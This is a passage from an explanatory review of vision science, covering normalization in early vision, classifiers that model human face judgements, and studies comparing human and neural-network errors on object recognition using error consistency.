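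Object information improved the predictions for every eye movement, from as early as 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The researchers concluded that simple features on their own mainly guide the first eye movement, and that the task largely determined where people looked during search. A good model of early vision, which limits what people can discriminate, therefore predicts poorly what they will choose to look at.

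Jannik Reichert and Wichmann rebuilt the 2017 model in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, so that other researchers can swap its parts or connect it to a neural network. They have since extended it in *A Modular Image-Computable Psychophysical Spatial Vision Model with Multi-Stage Noise*, so that users can add random noise at any stage and learn from data how normalization spreads across space and spatial frequency.

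### How far normalization reaches

Until recently, modellers had little behavioural evidence on how far across an image activity affects a filter's response. They usually made the response depend only on activity at the same point, or gave equal weight to activity everywhere in the image. Hassan and colleagues, with Schütt as senior author, set out to measure the extent of this influence.

Their target was a small patch of vertical stripes in the middle of a larger patch, the mask, with the same orientation, spatial frequency and alignment. They varied the mask in eight steps, from the size of the target to a disc 3 degrees in radius. A larger mask adds activity around the target but leaves the stripes beneath it unchanged. The threshold should therefore rise with mask size until the mask covers the whole normalization pool, and then stop rising. Seven observers each did 14,400 trials, with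 stripes of 1, 2 and 4 cycles per degree, masks of 15% and 40% contrast, and stimuli at the centre of gaze or 5 or 10 degrees away from it.

Away from the centre of gaze, thresholds rose and levelled off as predicted. Hassan and colleagues fitted the normalization formula with a pool whose weights fall off from its centre in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Its standard deviation was 0.65 cycles of the pattern, which is 0.65 degrees for stripes of 1 cycle per degree and about 0.16 degrees for stripes of 4. The pool was the same size at both distances from the centre of gaze and for both mask contrasts. A pool of fixed cortical size would have been clearly larger at 10 degrees than at 5, because the same distance on the cortex corresponds to about 1.5 times as much of the visual field there.

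To check the fitting method, they simulated 100 data sets with known pool sizes and recovered the sizes with an error of about 10%. A model whose pool shrinks as spatial frequency rises predicted the answers of left-out observers better than one with a single fixed size. The estimated human surround is a little under twice the diameter of a cell's central region. Recordings from monkeys give a somewhat larger average of about three times, but individual cells vary widely.

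At the centre of gaze, mask size made almost no difference, but raising mask contrast from 15% to 40% still raised thresholds by a factor of 1.4. The pool may be so small in central vision that the target already covers it, or sensitivity may fall off so steeply around the centre that the outer parts of the mask have little effect. The tasks also differed in that observers saw the two central stimuli one after the other but the two peripheral ones side by side. In a control experiment, presenting the peripheral stimuli successively nearly doubled thresholds, but they still rose with mask size, so the difference in task is an unlikely explanation. However, Schütt was the only observer in the control, which compared just two mask sizes.

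Modellers can account for the peripheral result by adding one blurring step to the 2017 model's calculation of the pool. The model needs no such change for central vision, where normalizing each point separately already fits. The plaid results remain unexplained, because Hassan and colleagues used masks with the same orientation as the target and so did not test how normalization combines different orientations.

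### Learning the rule from the answers

Nobody knows which filters to build for a task such as judging whether a face is male or female, so Wichmann and Arnulf Graf, at the Max Planck Institute, started from people's answers. In *Insights from Machine Learning Applied to Human Visual Classification* (2003), they had people classify photographs of faces by sex and recorded each judgement, how long it took and how confident the person was.

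The follow-up by Wichmann, Graf and colleagues (2005), in *Machine Learning Applied to Perception*, used 200 greyscale faces of 256 × 256 pixels. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns of variation in a data set, let the researchers describe each face by 200 numbers instead of 65,536. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

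s(x) = w·x + b

The classifier labels a face male if s is positive and female if s is negative. The boundary lies where s is zero, and a face's distance from it is s divided by the length of w. The researchers trained the classifiers on people's answers, which were wrong for 16% of the faces on average, so that the algorithms would learn the human boundary and the errors it produces.

They compared several ways of choosing the weights. A prototype classifier averages the male and female faces separately and assigns each new face to the nearer average. The Fisher discriminant does the same after allowing for how much faces vary within each sex. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side, so the faces closest to the boundary determine where it lies. The relevance vector machine is a related probabilistic method that bases its boundary on a small number of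 faces.

Graf, Wichmann and colleagues acknowledged in *Classification of faces in man and machine* (2006) that matching people's error rates can't settle which classifier is most like them. With 200 faces and 200 numbers describing each, a linear boundary can reproduce almost any set of labels. A face's distance from the boundary was more informative. Wichmann and Graf had found that faces close to the boundary seemed to need more processing by the brain, and in the 2006 paper distance tracked people's judgements, reaction times and confidence. The support vector machine did well on these comparisons, and the prototype classifier, long popular in neuroscience, did worse.

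### Testing a decision image

Because every step of the calculation is linear, the researchers could convert the weights w back into a picture, which they called a decision image. Its light and dark regions show which parts of a face most affect the classifier's answer, while grey regions have little effect. The eyes and mouth stood out more in the decision images of classifiers trained on people's answers than in those of classifiers trained on the true sex of each face. Wichmann and colleagues concluded that people rely heavily on these regions and miss useful information elsewhere.

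Experimenters can also test a decision image by adding it to a neutral-looking face, which should make the face look male, or subtracting it, which should make the face look female. The closer the image is to the rule people follow, the less of it should be needed. Four observers, including Wichmann, saw pairs of these altered faces side by side and judged which face was more male. The researchers fitted a psychometric function for each classifier, with the amount of decision image as the stimulus strength.

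On average, observers needed about 1.7 times as much of the prototype or Fisher image as of the support vector machine's image, with ratios from 1.2 to nearly 3. The relevance vector machine's image worked nearly as well as the support vector machine's. All four observers showed the same pattern, including the three who did not know the purpose of the study. The experiment ranked only these four directions of change, and Wichmann and colleagues noted that an untested one might have worked even better.

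After Wichmann moved to Berlin, Macke and Wichmann used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each answer, to derive decision images in *Estimating predictive stimulus features from psychophysical data* (2010). They could predict how likely an individual observer was to misjudge a particular face. The most predictive direction differed from the two that researchers had often assumed: the difference between the average male and female face, and the main direction in which faces vary.

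A classifier can predict an observer's answers accurately without using the same rule as the observer. Suppose that in a set of photographs heavy eyebrows usually go with a broad jaw. Someone who looks only at eyebrows and someone who looks only at jaws will give nearly the same answers, and a classifier that weighs both features can predict either person. Adding the classifier's decision image to a neutral face doesn't show which feature a person uses, because it changes the eyebrows and the jaw together. An experimenter would have to change one feature and leave the other alone.

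## Comparing people with neural networks

Deep neural networks now name the objects in ordinary photographs about as accurately as people do, but, like the face classifiers, they may follow different rules. Since 2017, Wichmann, Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel have tested this by giving people and networks the same images and comparing their errors.

People and networks both classify nearly all clear photographs correctly, so the researchers make the images harder to recognise by adding noise or blur, lowering the contrast, rotating the picture, or reducing it to a sketch or silhouette. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. An observer in a darkened room sees each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and picks one of 16 categories, such as dog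 or chair. The noise limits feedback from later to earlier stages of the observer's visual processing, because most of the networks have no such feedback. The networks mostly classify images into the 1,000 narrower categories of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, so the researchers average the probabilities for all the dog breeds to get one for "dog".

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe the early results. Noise that reduced people's accuracy to 50–60% reduced that of three well-known networks to about 6%, the level expected from guessing. Training networks on one distortion made them better than people at that distortion but hardly helped with others. People nearly always answered "cat" when shown a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, whereas networks trained on ImageNet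 chose the texture in 57–83% of cases. This preference is called texture bias. Shortcut learning is the broader tendency to rely on any regularity that predicts the labels in the training images, even if it fails elsewhere. For example, if photographers usually blur the background behind animals, a network can learn to detect animals from the blur.

### Counting shared errors

Two observers can both score 80% and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to measure how far two observers' errors coincide. The idea goes back to David Green, who argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict both averages and the answers on individual trials. Error consistency is calculated with Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters.

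For each image, the researchers record only whether each observer was right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the proportion of images that both got right or both got wrong. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

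κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they overlap less than that.

Suppose that a person names 80 of 100 images correctly and a network names 90. Chance predicts an agreement of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 images, κ is 0.06 / 0.26, or 0.23. The value depends on how many errors they share:

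| Images both get wrong | Images on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −0.15 |
| 2 (chance) | 74 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the person misses every image that the network misses, but κ is only 0.62 because the person also misses ten others. The highest possible κ falls quickly as the two accuracies diverge. It is 0.09 when the person is 90% accurate and the network is 30% accurate.

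A low κ between two observers with similar accuracies is evidence that they use different strategies, because observers who use the same strategy should find the same images difficult. A high κ is weaker evidence that they work in the same way, because different strategies can lead to the same errors, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested sixteen standard networks. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.62 between two networks, but was close to zero between a person and a network. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had called the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Its κ with people was 0.07, the same as ResNet-50's, an ordinary network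 without feedback. The κ between the two networks was 0.71.

### The 2021 benchmark

Geirhos and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2021. They collected 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and tested 52 networks, each trained on between one million and about a billion images. They released the data and software as a public benchmark.

The gap in robustness between people and networks was closing. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the image sets, and the amount of training data made the biggest difference. Standard designs trained on 14 million images or more outperformed a newer design trained on one million. Training networks to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes calculated to mislead them, made them rely more on shape but also made them more fragile in other ways. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut these networks'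 accuracy by 50%.

The networks' errors still differed from people's. The network with the most human-like errors was a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned pictures. But even the best networks reached only about half the error consistency found between people, according to Wichmann and Geirhos. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, had one of the lower scores on this measure.

On twelve of the image sets, including those with noise, low contrast and rotation, more accurate networks did not make errors that were more like people's. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting texture and shape), accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. Part of that relationship may be arithmetic, because the upper limit on κ rises as a network's accuracy gets closer to people's. People were more robust than the networks on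 these five sets, so a more accurate network was also closer to human accuracy.

Networks with very different designs made similar errors, and Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the networks had learned the same shortcuts from similar training images. If so, two networks of the same design trained on different image collections should make less similar errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same collection. Their tests supported this prediction.

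### Error bars for the benchmark

The benchmark gave each network's κ without a confidence interval. Klein, Meyen and colleagues, including Brendel and Wichmann, added intervals in their 2025 NeurIPS paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They bootstrapped the whole calculation 10,000 times, including the averaging over observers and distortions.

The difference between people and networks held up, but many of the differences between networks did not. Every network's 95% interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals. But the overall order was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, the proportion of pairs in the same order minus the proportion in reversed order, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94% of pairs kept their order.

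The same problem affects Brain-Score, which publicly ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and includes the 2021 behavioural data. A version of CLIP came first for error consistency, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second. Klein, Meyen and colleagues had to estimate the confidence intervals from summary scores, because Brain-Score does not store the networks' individual answers.

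The main cause is too few trials. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, which was roughly the size of the human–machine difference in the 2021 data. Most conditions in that benchmark had 160 to 640 images.

κ is even less reliable when accuracy is nearly perfect, because there are so few errors to compare. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports a κ of only 0.163 between two groups of people who were 96% and 95% correct on 550 trials. By these figures, the groups shared just five errors, and a sixth would have raised κ to 0.20. Klein, Meyen and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%.

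They also gave κ a more concrete meaning. If one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a fraction q of trials and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy, the observed agreement is q + (1 − q)c_exp. Putting this into the formula gives κ = q. Copying on 30% of trials would therefore produce a κ of 0.3 between equally accurate observers.

κ is harder to interpret when the person and the network differ in accuracy. In the example of the person at 80% and the network at 90%, a κ of 0.23 corresponds to 19% copying if the network copies the person, but 33% if the person copies the network. If people get half of the images right, κ equals the fraction that the network copies from them, whatever the network's accuracy. Klein, Meyen and colleagues therefore recommend this level for comparing several networks with people, although their general advice is 75%.

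### Very short presentations

Even if people and networks really do make different errors, networks could still be good models of the first rapid pass of signals through the visual system. People's errors might diverge later, through feedback, memory or reasoning. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) call this the reconciliation hypothesis in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*. If it is correct, people should resemble networks most when they have just enough time to recognise the image.

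Eight observers each did 5,760 trials at six presentation times between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds. The researchers cut the number of categories to eight, removed ambiguous or mislabelled photographs by hand, and followed each image with a noise mask. Observers had to tap their answer on a touchscreen within 800 milliseconds, but the researchers repeated the two longest presentation times with a longer response limit. The median response came after 694 milliseconds, compared with 863 in the 2021 experiments. The researchers subtracted the time it takes for signals to reach the relevant part of the brain and for the hand to move, and estimated that at most about 200 milliseconds remained for feedback.

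At a presentation time of 17 milliseconds, people were already 40% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But their error consistency with the ten networks started near zero and rose with presentation time, without an early peak. It never exceeded 0.4, the value known from earlier work. At every presentation time long enough to measure error consistency reliably, people agreed more with each other than with the networks.

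The evidence is weaker at the shortest times because unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. For a person at 40% and a network at 85%, which is about what the more modern networks scored on these images, κ cannot exceed 0.21, so those networks could not have shown a high peak at 17 milliseconds. At longer times people's accuracy rose to about 90%, so it must have passed through the networks' range, and no peak appeared there either. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann acknowledge that the masks and deadlines limited feedback but did not rule it out. All ten networks came from the 2021 benchmark's collection, so newer ones might behave differently.

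The study also found that error consistency between two observers can depend heavily on which images they are shown. Between a ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP, κ was 0 on clear photographs from ImageNet's training set but 0.67 on photographs from its validation set, which are kept back for testing. With strong noise or blur, it no longer mattered which set the photographs came from.

### Blurring the input

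The second 2026 study began with Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. Imagen held the benchmark record for error consistency, at 0.31, and earlier work had suggested that learning to generate images made it more human-like. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine detail and keeping coarse structure.

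They tested this explanation on an openly available version of CLIP that does not generate images. They altered only the pictures the network received, while the human data still came from the unaltered pictures.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
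| CLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shape bias is the proportion of choices that follow shape when shape and texture conflict, excluding answers that match neither. The best blur, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, halved the gap between the previous record and the human average, from 0.12 to 0.06. Blurring also helped almost all the other networks Wolff and colleagues tried, but beyond a certain point more blur reduced error consistency again.

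The blurred network's accuracy fell to exactly the human average, while its error consistency with people (κ) rose. The blur must have caused errors on images that people also found difficult, because extra random errors would have lowered κ at these accuracies. Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail reduced both accuracy and error consistency.

Wolff and colleagues explain the effect through the contrast sensitivity function, which describes how sensitive people are to stripes of each spatial frequency. When images are shown briefly, this sensitivity shifts towards coarse patterns. The Gaussian that best fit the sensitivity curve at 200 milliseconds was about as wide as the one that maximised error consistency. When they used the human sensitivity curve as the filter, κ was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the value for the best blur. On this account, the networks in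 the original comparison received fine detail that barely reaches a person's visual cortex in so short a time.

They also calculated that a network with the best possible pattern of errors would reach a κ of 0.674 with people. This is well above the average between people, because the network could agree with each person more than they agree with one another. But it would have to be only 67% accurate. As accuracy approaches 100%, κ approaches zero, so a network that is better than people at the task must score lower on this measure.

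### Do the two results fit together?

In one study, ten networks stayed at or below 0.4 at every presentation time, while in the other, a simple blur moved a network most of the way to the human average. The figures do not conflict, because the studies used different images, categories and averages. Both results also place at least part of the difference between people and networks early in vision, because the short presentations left little time for feedback and the blur is applied before the network processes the image.

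But the blur cannot be the whole explanation. In one condition of the presentation-time study, both people and networks received images blurred with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. A further blur of 2.5 pixels would have raised this only to about 5.6, because blurs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The networks therefore had little surplus detail to lose, but they still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Networks must also process coarse structure differently from people, which is consistent with blurring having closed only half of the benchmark gap.

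Neither study matched the blur to each presentation time, which could test the two ideas together. If Wolff and colleagues are right, shorter presentations should require stronger blur, and κ at those times should rise once the network's input matches the observer's.

### Tools or models

In their 2023 review, Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish tools from models. A tool helps scientists reach a result but is not itself of scientific interest. Deep networks are already excellent tools, for example in tracking animals' movements in video or showing how much can be learned from images alone. A model is a concrete version of a theory. It should predict behaviour, ideally down to errors on individual images, and help explain it. The filter models of early vision explain behaviour well because each part has a known function, but a network with millions of weights remains largely opaque.

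Wichmann and Geirhos judged networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects at a glance. Besides texture bias and errors unlike those people make, they cited work by other researchers in which unusual viewpoints cut most networks' accuracy from 70–80% to below 20%. They also cited adversarial perturbations, such as changing each pixel of a photograph of bananas by at most 1%, which can make a standard network label it a crocodile. They conjectured that no change this small could do the same to a person, and invited others to prove them wrong. They stressed that their verdict applied to networks at the time and that they saw no reason in principle why networks could not become adequate models.

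Other researchers put more weight on comparisons with the brain. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the activity of nerve cells in a monkey's visual cortex. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann call this predictive power perhaps the strongest argument for networks as models, and they note that networks far outperform hand-built models on Brain-Score. But they argue that prediction alone does not show a shared mechanism. In an example they take from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, a digital watch predicts an analogue one very well but works on different principles. CORnet-S, for example, led Brain-Score but made errors like those of an ordinary network.

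The disagreement is partly about which behaviour a model has to reproduce. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann consider it essential that the same images be easy or difficult for models and people. A defender of networks can answer that errors on degraded images also reflect differences in the input, which a fair test should first remove. The blurring study supports this objection, because it removed half of the remaining gap without changing the network. The 2023 verdict was therefore partly based on an unequal comparison. The presentation-time study supports the verdict, because it makes late feedback an unlikely explanation for the rest of the gap. The 2025 error bars matter to both sides, because small differences in error consistency cannot show that one network is more human-like than another.

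Nobody yet knows whether a network that makes more human-like errors also predicts brain activity better. Wolff and colleagues did not test this because Brain-Score rescales the benchmark's images in a way that interferes with the blur. A fair comparison would require changing Brain-Score's procedure and re-evaluating every other network.
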